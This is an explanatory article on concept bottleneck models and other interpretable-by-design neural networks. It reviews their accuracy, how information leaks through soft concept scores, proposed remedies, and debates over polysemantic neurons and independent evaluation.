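# Independent scrutiny of neural networks designed to be interpretable: concept bottlenecks and activation functions

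## What interpretable-by-design models promise

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. It learns the strengths of the connections between units (its weights) from training examples. The numbers in its middle layers usually have no agreed meaning, so even the engineers who built the network often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Many researchers train a network for accuracy alone and study it afterward, which is called post-hoc explanation. Others make the network interpretable by design, constraining it before training so that people can read some of its internal quantities directly. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) calls this approach "ante-hoc" and gives the concept bottleneck model as a promising example.

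Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building models that people can read. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so in practice the two disagree on some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even when the outputs match, the explanation can misdescribe how the black box produced them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, although the original never uses race. A model "constrained in model form" avoids this problem because its own workings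 are the explanation.

It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to neural networks. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which a judge could check in full. Rudin allows for a spectrum from such fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. A deep network with one readable layer belongs nearer the lightly constrained end, because the layers before the readable one are as opaque as those of any other network.

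### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a network that first predicts a list of human-named concepts and then predicts its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form. Researchers had built similar systems for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary networks later became more accurate. The concept predictor, g, maps the input x to k numbers, one for each concept, and the label predictor, f, maps those numbers to the answer, so the whole model computes f(g(x)).

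Koh and colleagues' main example is grading knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists judge its severity from signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. In a CBM, g turns the pixels of an x-ray into a score for each sign, and f turns the scores into a grade. A doctor can look at the scores, and can also change one and rerun f to see whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis without the narrowed joint. To convert an existing network into a CBM, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and add a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its own concept. The training data must therefore include human annotations of the concepts, but the trained model needs only the x-ray.

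Let c stand for the annotated concepts and y for the correct answer. The loss Lc measures how far the predicted concepts lie from the annotations, summed over all the concepts, and Ly measures how far the predicted answer lies from y. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, each of which minimises its losses over the whole training set:

- Independent training chooses g to minimise Lc(g(x), c) and, separately, chooses f to minimise Ly(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from human annotations and receives predicted concepts only when the model is in use.
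- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and chooses f to minimise Ly(f(g(x)), y). The label predictor can adapt to the errors that g habitually makes.
- Joint training chooses f and g together to minimise Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ·Lc(g(x), c).

The positive weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors relative to errors in the answer. As λ shrinks toward zero, the joint model becomes a standard network that ignores the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training. At values in between, training can adjust the concept scores to improve the answer. Koh and colleagues picked the value that gave the best answers on validation data while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for a second task, identifying birds. Concepts count for more in the bird task than 0.01 suggests, because λ multiplies the sum of 112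 separate concept losses.

Designers also have to decide what g passes to f. A soft concept is a real-valued score, and a hard concept is a yes or no. In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives logits, which are unbounded scores that a sigmoid function converts into probabilities. A logit of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 and a logit of 3 to 0.95. A reader would take either to mean that the attribute is present, but f's prediction can differ between the two. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes a hard variant that predicts from binarised concepts, so f would receive the same "yes" in both cases. The choice also affects accuracy. Koh and colleagues found that even passing probabilities instead of logits, which keeps the concepts soft, raised the joint model's error on birds from 0.199 to 0.224.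 They suspected that the sigmoid made training harder.

### Accuracy on knees and birds

The knee data are 36,369 x-ray images of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows patients who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues split the data so that no person appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Radiologists had scored 18 signs besides the overall grade. Koh and colleagues used 10 of them as concepts and dropped the other eight, which were absent from at least 95% of the training data, partly because including them made the grade predictions worse. For most of the 10, the radiologists had examined only people with a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier practice and entered zero. As a result, the concepts could not distinguish most grade 0 knees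 from grade 1 knees, so they merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

The bird dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers with no expertise in birds had marked each photograph for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and they often disagreed. For example, one worker marked a belly as red where another chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues settled these disagreements by majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got that label. Koh and colleagues then kept only the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote.

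The vote removes noise, but it also gives all birds of a species the same list of attributes, which records what is typical of the species whether or not the photograph shows it. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation fails for birds with a body part out of view and for species in which the sexes or ages look different. High concept accuracy on these data therefore means that a model's predictions match the attributes typical of each species.

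The table gives average errors on held-out test data. The error is measured for x-rays by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical size of the error in grade units, and for birds by the share of wrong predictions.

| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
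| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |

On x-rays, the joint CBM had a lower error than the standard network, 0.418 against 0.441. The difference was larger than the variation between training runs, but only about a fortieth of a grade. The sequential CBM matched the standard network with roughly a quarter of the data. On birds, the standard network did better, misidentifying the species 17.5% of the time, against 19.9% for the joint CBM and about 24% for the other two CBMs. Koh and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable overall, which is fair for the x-rays but somewhat generous for the birds.

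On birds, the joint model's species error is more than four percentage points below the sequential model's, while its concept error is only slightly lower, at 0.031 against 0.034. The gain may be partly due to slightly more accurate concept predictions. It may also be partly due to concept scores that carry information beyond the named attributes, which f can use to predict the species. Concept accuracy cannot separate these two effects.

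Koh and colleagues rescaled the x-ray concepts to a standard deviation of 1, so a predictor that always guessed the average would have an RMSE of about 1. The concept error of 0.53 means that g captures roughly 70% of the variation in the radiologists' scores, which is useful but well short of perfect. For birds, Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent attributes at about one to nine on average. At that ratio, a predictor that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about a tenth of the time. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it doesn't count correct absences, and the CBM's F1 score was 0.92.

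The entries marked "probe" are for linear probes, a post-hoc method of explanation. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a concept from the activations of a finished network, here one trained without concepts. The probes did clearly worse than the CBMs on both tasks, with an F1 score of 0.77 on birds, so it helps to train for concepts when people know in advance which ones they want.

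Koh and colleagues also ran a harder test, cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. Each species had its own kind of background during training, and they shuffled the pairings at test time. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of photographs, against 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs. Attributes such as black wings occur in many species and so on many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting attributes than for predicting species. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say the result depends on which concepts are used and how the data change between training and testing.

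### Three separate claims

Calling a CBM "interpretable" tends to conflate three claims: that it predicts the named concepts accurately, that its answer depends only on those concepts, and that a person can improve the answer by correcting a wrong concept. The concept errors in the table directly test only the first claim. Koh and colleagues caution that a model that relies on spurious correlations can still score well on this test if the validation data contain the same correlations.

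In one sense the dependence claim is true by construction, because the label predictor's only input is the k numbers. But those numbers may carry more than their concepts. Almudévar and colleagues point out that training pushes each number to contain enough information to recover its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. They call the number a sufficient but not minimal representation of the concept. In the worst case, a single number could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss. A doctor who reads "bone spur: present" would then learn something true about the knee but would not see the other information that the label predictor received.

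If a concept's number carries extra information, correcting it changes more than the named concept. Koh and colleagues tested correction only in simulation, using the dataset's annotations in place of a human expert. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested it with 705 people in two studies, one on sorting fraudulent emails from legitimate ones and one on telling two sparrow species apart. Each CBM had six concepts, and the researchers arranged for it to be right on 80% of the items each person saw. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its concepts, and some could change the concepts and watch the answer update.

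In the email study, unaided participants were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer were right 81% of the time, and both groups who also saw concepts reached 83%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the answer alone. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs can help people more than an uninterpretable model does, but only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the controls. An email concept such as "operational tone" is much harder to verify than a visual concept such as a striped chest.

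### Neurons that respond to several things

Someone has to write a CBM's list of concepts in advance. A second kind of design instead tries to make the units that a network forms for itself readable one at a time. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the word usually means a unit of the feedforward (MLP) layer, whose value comes out of a nonlinear activation function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for directions that the architecture singles out, as an activation function does when it acts on each unit separately. Otherwise there would be no reason to expect one unit to mean anything. A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing and a polysemantic neuron to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in an image classifier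 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to analyse, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections between meanings. Researchers now disagree about how common such neurons are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, estimates that about 90% of neurons in one modern language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that most neurons in another model have a single dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron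 Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that what neurons add to a model's output contained two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, which is compatible with one neuron serving different purposes on different occasions.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A layer with n neurons can fit only n mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If features use these nearly perpendicular directions, one active feature looks like a faint activation of others, and this interference reduces accuracy. The loss is small when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because two of them then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed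 the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, but stored more, with some interference, when they were sparse. This doesn't settle whether large networks do the same, and Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now argues that the field misread its early evidence from image models. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might train networks free of polysemantic neurons. The softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function meant to discourage superposition, is an attempt to do so.

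### What counts as an independent test

The people who invent a design usually run its first tests and choose what to test it on. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, noted that most articles in fields such as machine learning present new methods, and that many journals give little consideration to studies that only compare existing ones. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, a study of biological software, sets out Boulesteix's criteria for a neutral comparison: comparing tools is the article's main purpose, its authors generally had no part in developing them, and the test data and measures are sensible.

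A test of an interpretable design is independent to the extent that people other than the designers run it and choose the task, the data and the measure. Koh and colleagues' accuracy figures meet neither condition, though that does not make them wrong. The user studies by Bogani and colleagues come from a separate team and use a new measure, the accuracy of people working with the model, but one of their two tasks uses the same bird photographs. In the dispute over neurons, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a measure from Tigges and colleagues to 23 models, where the original work had used one. The measure is the share of neurons a model can lose on each token of text before its predictions worsen by a set amount. The share a model must keep fell with size in all four families of dense models. In one family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the number of neurons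 rose about twentyfold. Reusing a measure in this way can show whether a result holds elsewhere, but not whether the measure was a good one.

Critics also have a stake in the results. Almudévar and colleagues had no part in the original CBM, but their article introduces a replacement for it. Their argument that the concept loss leaves room for extra information is independent criticism, and anyone can check it against the formula. But the experiments showing that their replacement does better are again tests by a model's own designers.

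## How information leaks through a concept bottleneck

The joint model outperformed the sequential one in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, perhaps partly because of information leakage. Leakage occurs when predicted concepts carry information beyond whether the named concepts are present.

Leakage can be defined exactly using mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount, usually in bits, by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Ci be the human annotation of concept i, Ĉi the number that the concept predictor passes on for it, and Y the correct answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, the number carries more information about the answer than the annotation does (I(Ĉi; Y) > I(Ci; Y)). In inter-concept leakage, it carries more information about some other concept j than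 the annotation does (I(Ĉi; Cj) > I(Ci; Cj)). The annotation has to be the baseline because concepts are supposed to be informative. For example, a bone spur is evidence of a knee's grade, and black wings often go with a black tail.

Almudévar and colleagues set a stricter standard. Once the annotation is known, the number should carry no further information about the input X, that is, I(Ĉi; X | Ci) = 0. A trace of the background then counts as leakage even if it is useless for the answer, and so does uncertainty, even when it is warranted. If a bone spur is half hidden and the model gives it 0.6 instead of 0.95, the number carries information about the x-ray besides the presence of the spur.

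### Why a score carries more than yes or no

A typical concept predictor computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, of the activations h in its last hidden layer, and a sigmoid turns that sum into a probability. The concept's decision boundary is the set of points where the sum is zero, which gives a probability of 0.5. Dividing the sum by the length of w gives the distance of h from the boundary, with the sign showing which side h is on. A soft score preserves this distance as well as the side, whereas a yes-or-no output preserves only the side. The soft score therefore also indicates where the input lies among the rest of the data.

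Suppose, for example, that a concept predictor for "is 4" receives four kinds of image, none of which shows a 4.

| Digit shown | "Is 4" score | Rounded to yes or no | Above 0.07? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even) | 0.02 | no | no |
| 2 (even) | 0.04 | no | no |
| 7 (odd) | 0.10 | no | yes |
| 9 (odd) | 0.12 | no | yes |

All four rounded concept scores are correct, so concept accuracy is 100%, but they can't be used to tell whether the digit is odd or even. With the raw scores, a label predictor can separate odd from even perfectly using a threshold of 0.07. Nobody trained the concept predictor to make this distinction. The scores differ because the odd digits in this example look a little more like a 4.

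Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found the same effect in real handwriting. They took images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, left out every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They sequentially trained a CBM with two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and its label predictor learned to tell odd from even using the two predicted concept probabilities. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values would have allowed only chance accuracy, 50%, but the label predictor was right on 69% of the test images.

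To find out where the extra 19 points came from, Mahinpei and colleagues computed the direction along which the images vary most, their first principal component. An image's position along this direction predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is 4" and "is 5" scores correlated with that position at −0.72 and −0.67, respectively. Each score therefore roughly tracked a position that happens to separate odd digits from even ones.

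The experiment is an extreme case because the training images also contained no 4s or 5s, so the concept predictor was trained only on the label "no". A perfectly fitted predictor would give zero for every image, and its scores would carry no information. The 69% reflects variation in the scores that training had not removed.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues avoids this weakness. It used artificial points with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, with 300 points for each concept, and the boundary for the answer cut across the concepts. A network given the true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. The concept predictor was right 87.0% of the time, yet a label predictor trained on its outputs reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network given the features themselves. Adding a sigmoid to the concept outputs lowered the label predictor's accuracy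 to 89.5%. The sigmoid doesn't change what the concepts mean, so a soft CBM's accuracy is not evidence of how closely its concepts relate to the answer.

If soft concept scores act as coordinates, adding more concepts should leak more information, even if the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, again predicting whether each digit was odd or even. They defined each concept with a random plane through the space of pixel values, making the concept true of images on one side and false of those on the other. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, first for predictions from the concepts' true labels and then for predictions from a concept predictor's soft scores.

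| Number of random concepts | True yes-or-no labels | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all 784 pixels reached 99%. With 100 random concepts, most of the pixels' information about the answer had passed through the bottleneck. The advantage of soft scores over true labels grew with each step, from 3.4 to 14.1 points.

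### When training rewards leakage

In all these experiments, the concept predictor was trained without information about the answer, so leakage was a by-product. Joint training encourages leakage because it also adjusts the concept predictor to reduce errors in the answer.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts cannot tell them apart. But the concept predictor can learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat and slightly below it for a dog, and the label predictor can learn to compare the two scores. This barely raises the concept loss. Suppose both concepts get 0.95. The usual concept loss (cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) then adds up to about 0.1026. With scores of 0.96 and 0.94, it is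 0.1027. Meanwhile, the label loss can drop from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to almost zero, so the total loss falls for any sensible weight λ on the concept loss.

The incentive to leak information is strongest when the bottleneck lacks a concept the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task from three independent random numbers. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the answer was whether at least two of them were. The model's inputs were seven features computed from the numbers. One CBM had only two of the three concepts, with one unit for each, and was trained to predict the concepts and the answer jointly.

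The two true concepts agree half the time, and the answer is then certain. When they disagree, the answer depends on the missing number, and a guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is therefore 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put it at about 83%, which seems to be a mistake.) The best possible AUC is 0.875. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network given the two true labels reached exactly these limits, whereas the CBM reached an AUC of 0.999.

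The model's two units did well on the usual test, predicting their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. But each also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where a unit with no leakage would score 0.5. Raising λ far enough suppressed the leakage, but the model lost much of its accuracy. Some leakage remained even in a CBM with all three concepts, where each unit predicted the other two with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, although the concepts were independent in the data.

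### Sequential training, spare units and whitening

Sequential training removes the incentive to leak that joint training supplies, but information can still leak as long as the concept scores stay soft. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the concept predictor be trained without any information about the answer. Sequential training does this, yet the parity model was trained sequentially and still leaked. The concept predictor has no reason to encode the answer, but the label predictor then trains on the finished scores and picks up whatever in them is useful. The misunderstanding that sequential training prevents leakage persists in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which calls it a "zero-leakage protocol" because the task loss can no longer alter the concepts.

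Independent training goes further because the label predictor learns only from annotations, which are all zeros and ones. The scores still contain the extra information, but the predictor never learns to decode values such as 0.04 and 0.12.

Another idea is to add a separate unit for the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third unit, tied to no concept, to the CBM that lacked one of its three concepts. They hoped that it would encode the missing concept and keep that information out of the named units. The added unit was unreliable, predicting the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across repeated runs, and in some runs it also encoded information about the named concepts. The named units still predicted the missing concept, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The joint loss does not penalize the model for using the named units instead of the added one to carry this information.

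Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, removes the correlations between a layer's dimensions and rotates them so that the examples of each chosen concept score highest along one dimension. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to say whether digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4, and aligned two dimensions with "is 1" and "is 2". Most attempts aligned only one concept well, so they examined a model that had aligned both and passed all three of the purity checks used by Chen and colleagues. A small extra network could still predict "is 1", "is 2" or "is 3" from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy. With six digits, always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, so the leak is smaller than the 95% figure suggests, but the dimensions were still far from pure.

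The failure has two causes. First, each dimension in this model is a grid of activations, but the purity checks reduce the grid to a single number and miss the rest. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² have zero correlation, even though u determines u². The leak also distorted the explanation. The concepts "is 1" and "is 2" matter equally to the answer, but the final layer gave their dimensions weights of 0.874 and 0.056.

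In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues propose Monte Carlo dropout as another way to keep soft scores. This method runs a network many times with random units switched off. They report that it yields soft concepts without leaked information.

### Leakage through hard concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues warn that using hard concepts everywhere may not be enough, even though rounding removed the leak in the four-image example. They cite the 78% accuracy achieved with the true labels of 100 random concepts, which shows that many irrelevant facts can together identify an image. Strictly, this is not leakage, because each label contains only what its concept means, which is the side of a plane an image lies on. Still, someone who saw an accurate model with 100 plausible concept names might wrongly conclude that the names explained its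 accuracy.

Hard concepts can leak in the strict sense through their errors. Suppose a model wrongly outputs "yes" to "is 4" for every 9 and "no" for all other digits, in data without 4s. A "yes" then means that the digit is odd, and rounding keeps this information because the error itself carries it. Each concept can leak at most one bit, but there may be many concepts. A 4% error rate on the 112 bird attributes amounts to four or five wrong attributes per photograph, and which ones are wrong could depend on the species. A label predictor could exploit these errors only if it were trained on predicted concepts, because the annotations don't contain them.

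In practice the leakage seems slight. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) compared three hard and three soft models, none of which they had designed, on three image datasets. They found almost no leakage in the hard models and consistently more in the soft ones.

### The argument from the training objective

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models never had a bottleneck. They say the training objective rewards a unit for including information about its concept but never penalises it for including other information. The argument has several premises, some more secure than others.

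That training rewards including the concept is beyond dispute. The concept loss is low only if the concept can be recovered from its number.

In the general model they describe, a small network called the concept head reads the concept off the number. Training never penalises extra information in that number, because the network could ignore it. In a standard CBM, however, and in the CBMs in their own experiments, the concept head is a sigmoid, so a score that strays from the annotation incurs a loss. For the four images without a 4, the cross-entropy is 0.02 at the lowest score and 0.13 at the highest, so further training would push all four scores toward zero and closer together.

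The penalty quickly becomes very small, though. Logits of −10 and −11 both mean "certainly not a 4" and both give a loss below 0.0001, but a label predictor that receives logits can use the one-unit difference between them. When an image leaves a concept uncertain, the best possible score is a probability that varies with the image. The premise would be safer if it said that a standard CBM penalises extra information very little, which is enough for the cat and dog example.

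Almudévar and colleagues also hold that the loss on the answer rewards extra information whenever the concepts do not fully determine the answer, that is, whenever I(Y; X | C) > 0, where C is the full list of annotated concepts. A concept set is complete when this quantity is zero. Mahinpei and colleagues' CBM with a missing concept supports this claim. How often real concept sets are incomplete is an empirical question, but few lists of a hundred attributes can capture everything in a photograph that is relevant to the answer.

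Leakage can happen, but a network might still discard information it doesn't need. Almudévar and colleagues tested this on two sets of artificial images in which they controlled every factor. In the first set, Shapes3D, the task was to name the shape of an object in a room, and the orientation was irrelevant. They trained one classifier to predict the orientation from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's internal numbers. Adding the internal numbers of a standard network removed 42.7% of the uncertainty about orientation, while adding those of a CBM removed 20.6%. In the second set, MPI3D, the figures for a similarly irrelevant factor were 11.3% and 7.4%.

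The concept bottleneck model did keep some useless information, which supports the paper's case. But it kept about half as much as the standard network on Shapes3D and two thirds as much on MPI3D, so "never a bottleneck" is too strong.

### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues propose the minimal CBM, which adds the missing penalty to the losses for the answer and the concepts. This third term, weighted by γ, measures how far each number lies from a value that depends only on the annotation. It is based on the information bottleneck principle, which is to keep a representation's information about one variable and discard the rest. The penalty is meant to reduce I(Ĉi; X | Ci), the strict definition of leakage. This quantity cannot be computed directly, so they derive an upper bound, which simplifies to a squared distance plus a constant when the noise is normally distributed.

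For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are +3 for present and −3 for absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number. As logits, the four scores in the invented example are about −3.9, −3.2, −2.2 and −2.0. The penalty would pull them all toward −3, and the noise would hide most of the remaining difference.

Almudévar and colleagues then withheld some factors or attributes relevant to the answer. They measured what percentage of the uncertainty about these the model's numbers removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. Each table cell gives that percentage, followed by the accuracy of the answer. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

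| Dataset | CBM | Minimal CBM, weak penalty | Minimal CBM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial) | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (artificial) | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On the artificial images, the strong penalty works. Accuracy falls to about the level of hard models, which scored 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D, so the predictions seem to depend only on the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues rightly say that this fall is not a defect, because the lost accuracy came from information the model was not supposed to use. The noise might explain some of the effect, since their ordinary CBMs had none, but it cannot explain all of it, because leakage fell as the penalty rose while the noise stayed the same.

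On Shapes3D, the weak penalty cut measured leakage to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly, even though the concepts support only about 30% accuracy. The measurement covered the colours of the floor and walls but not the shape, so information about shape must have been leaking. Low leakage for some withheld factors does not show that the bottleneck blocks all of them.

The remedy did little on photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 fell from 18.5% to 17.6%, and the drop on bird images was about as large as the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely for varied data.

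Alshami and colleagues independently tested the minimal CBM in a comparison of six designs. One of their datasets, PartImageNet, has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. A model trained on the true concepts gets about 12% of the classes right. The minimal CBM got 72%, compared with 71% for the ordinary soft CBM and 77% for a standard network. Most of that accuracy must come from information that the concepts do not contain. On birds, the minimal CBM had the highest species accuracy of the six designs, at 74%, but its concept accuracy was 72%, compared with 95% or 96% for the others. Its designers had reported concept accuracy of about 96% on the same dataset. A different network or penalty strength might explain the discrepancy. Either way, the clean results on artificial images have not carried over to photographs.

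### Making hard concepts more accurate

Havasi and colleagues start with hard CBMs, which already resist leakage, and ask why they are less accurate than soft ones. They suggest that the concept set may be incomplete, or that the concept predictor may be too inexpressive because it predicts each concept separately. Soft CBMs make up for both problems by leaking information.

In their hard CBM, the label predictor trains on concept annotations. To classify a new input, the model samples 200 complete lists of yes-or-no concepts from the predicted probabilities and averages the label predictor's outputs. This differs from rounding because the average still depends on the exact probabilities. However, the label predictor did not train on those probabilities, so it could not learn to use information hidden in them.

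Drawing concepts separately can produce unlikely combinations when the concepts are related. If a picture doesn't show clearly whether an animal has fur or scales, the predictor may give each a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the lists will then contain both fur and scales, and another quarter will contain neither. Havasi and colleagues solve this with an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order, using both the input and the concepts already drawn. Once it has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero.

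They tested it on the CUB birds and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever" that they had defined from the patients' vital signs. Both concept sets were complete. The table shows percentages on test data. In the concept columns, a prediction counts as correct only if every concept is right, which is much stricter than the per-concept accuracy that Koh and colleagues used.

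| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The soft joint bird model with λ = 0.01 gives the clearest sign of leakage here. It almost never got all 112 attributes right, but it named the species correctly 82.1% of the time. The autoregressive model was nearly as accurate on species, and it got every attribute right in 81.4% of photographs.

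Part of that gain on birds may come from other differences between the models. The hard models had a label predictor with a hidden layer of 200 units and trained for 150 or 200 passes through the data, while the soft ones had a purely linear predictor and trained for 60. The closeness of 81.4% and 81.7% is also suspicious. Koh and colleagues' majority vote had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so a predictor that takes its own earlier predictions as input can work out the species from the first few attributes and fill in the rest. On the hospital records, where the label predictors and the length of training were alike, the autoregressive model scored half a percentage point higher than the best soft model. It took over six times as long per pass as the ordinary hard model.

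In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) points to two limits of the autoregressive model. It must process concepts one at a time, both in training and in use. It can also only approximate how a correction should change the other concepts, because users correct concepts in an arbitrary order rather than the model's fixed one. Park's alternative sorts inputs into unnamed groups with typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body, and still passes hard concepts to the label predictor. It identified bird species with 72.4% accuracy, against 67.3% for an ordinary hard CBM and 67.5% for a soft one. Soft concepts had almost no advantage over hard ones in these experiments, so the gap Havasi and colleagues set out to close depends heavily on how the models are trained.

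A more expressive concept predictor cannot supply information that the concepts lack. On PartImageNet, Alshami and colleagues found that the autoregressive model got 9% of the classes right. For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues propose a side-channel, a set of extra unnamed yes-or-no units that the model learns. This resembles the spare unit that failed for Mahinpei and colleagues, but here the label predictor receives the true values of the named concepts while the side-channel is trained. Distorting the predicted concepts would therefore not improve label prediction, so the missing information has to go into the unnamed units.

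When Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concepts, a model with a side-channel of unnamed units matched the accuracy of a soft joint CBM. A small additional network can predict those units from the named concepts, so a user can switch the side-channel off and get an answer based on the named concepts alone. With the side-channel off, accuracy fell to that of a hard model without a side-channel. Comparing the two modes gives a completeness score, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), which is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts hold. A score of 1 means the concept set is complete.

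Espinosa Zarlenga counts side-channels as a form of leakage because the answer still draws on information outside the named concepts. A user who leaves the side-channel on gets only a partial explanation. The completeness score estimates how much is missing, whereas a soft score, such as 0.96 for "fur", doesn't indicate that anything is missing.

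## Whether a predicted concept rests on the right evidence

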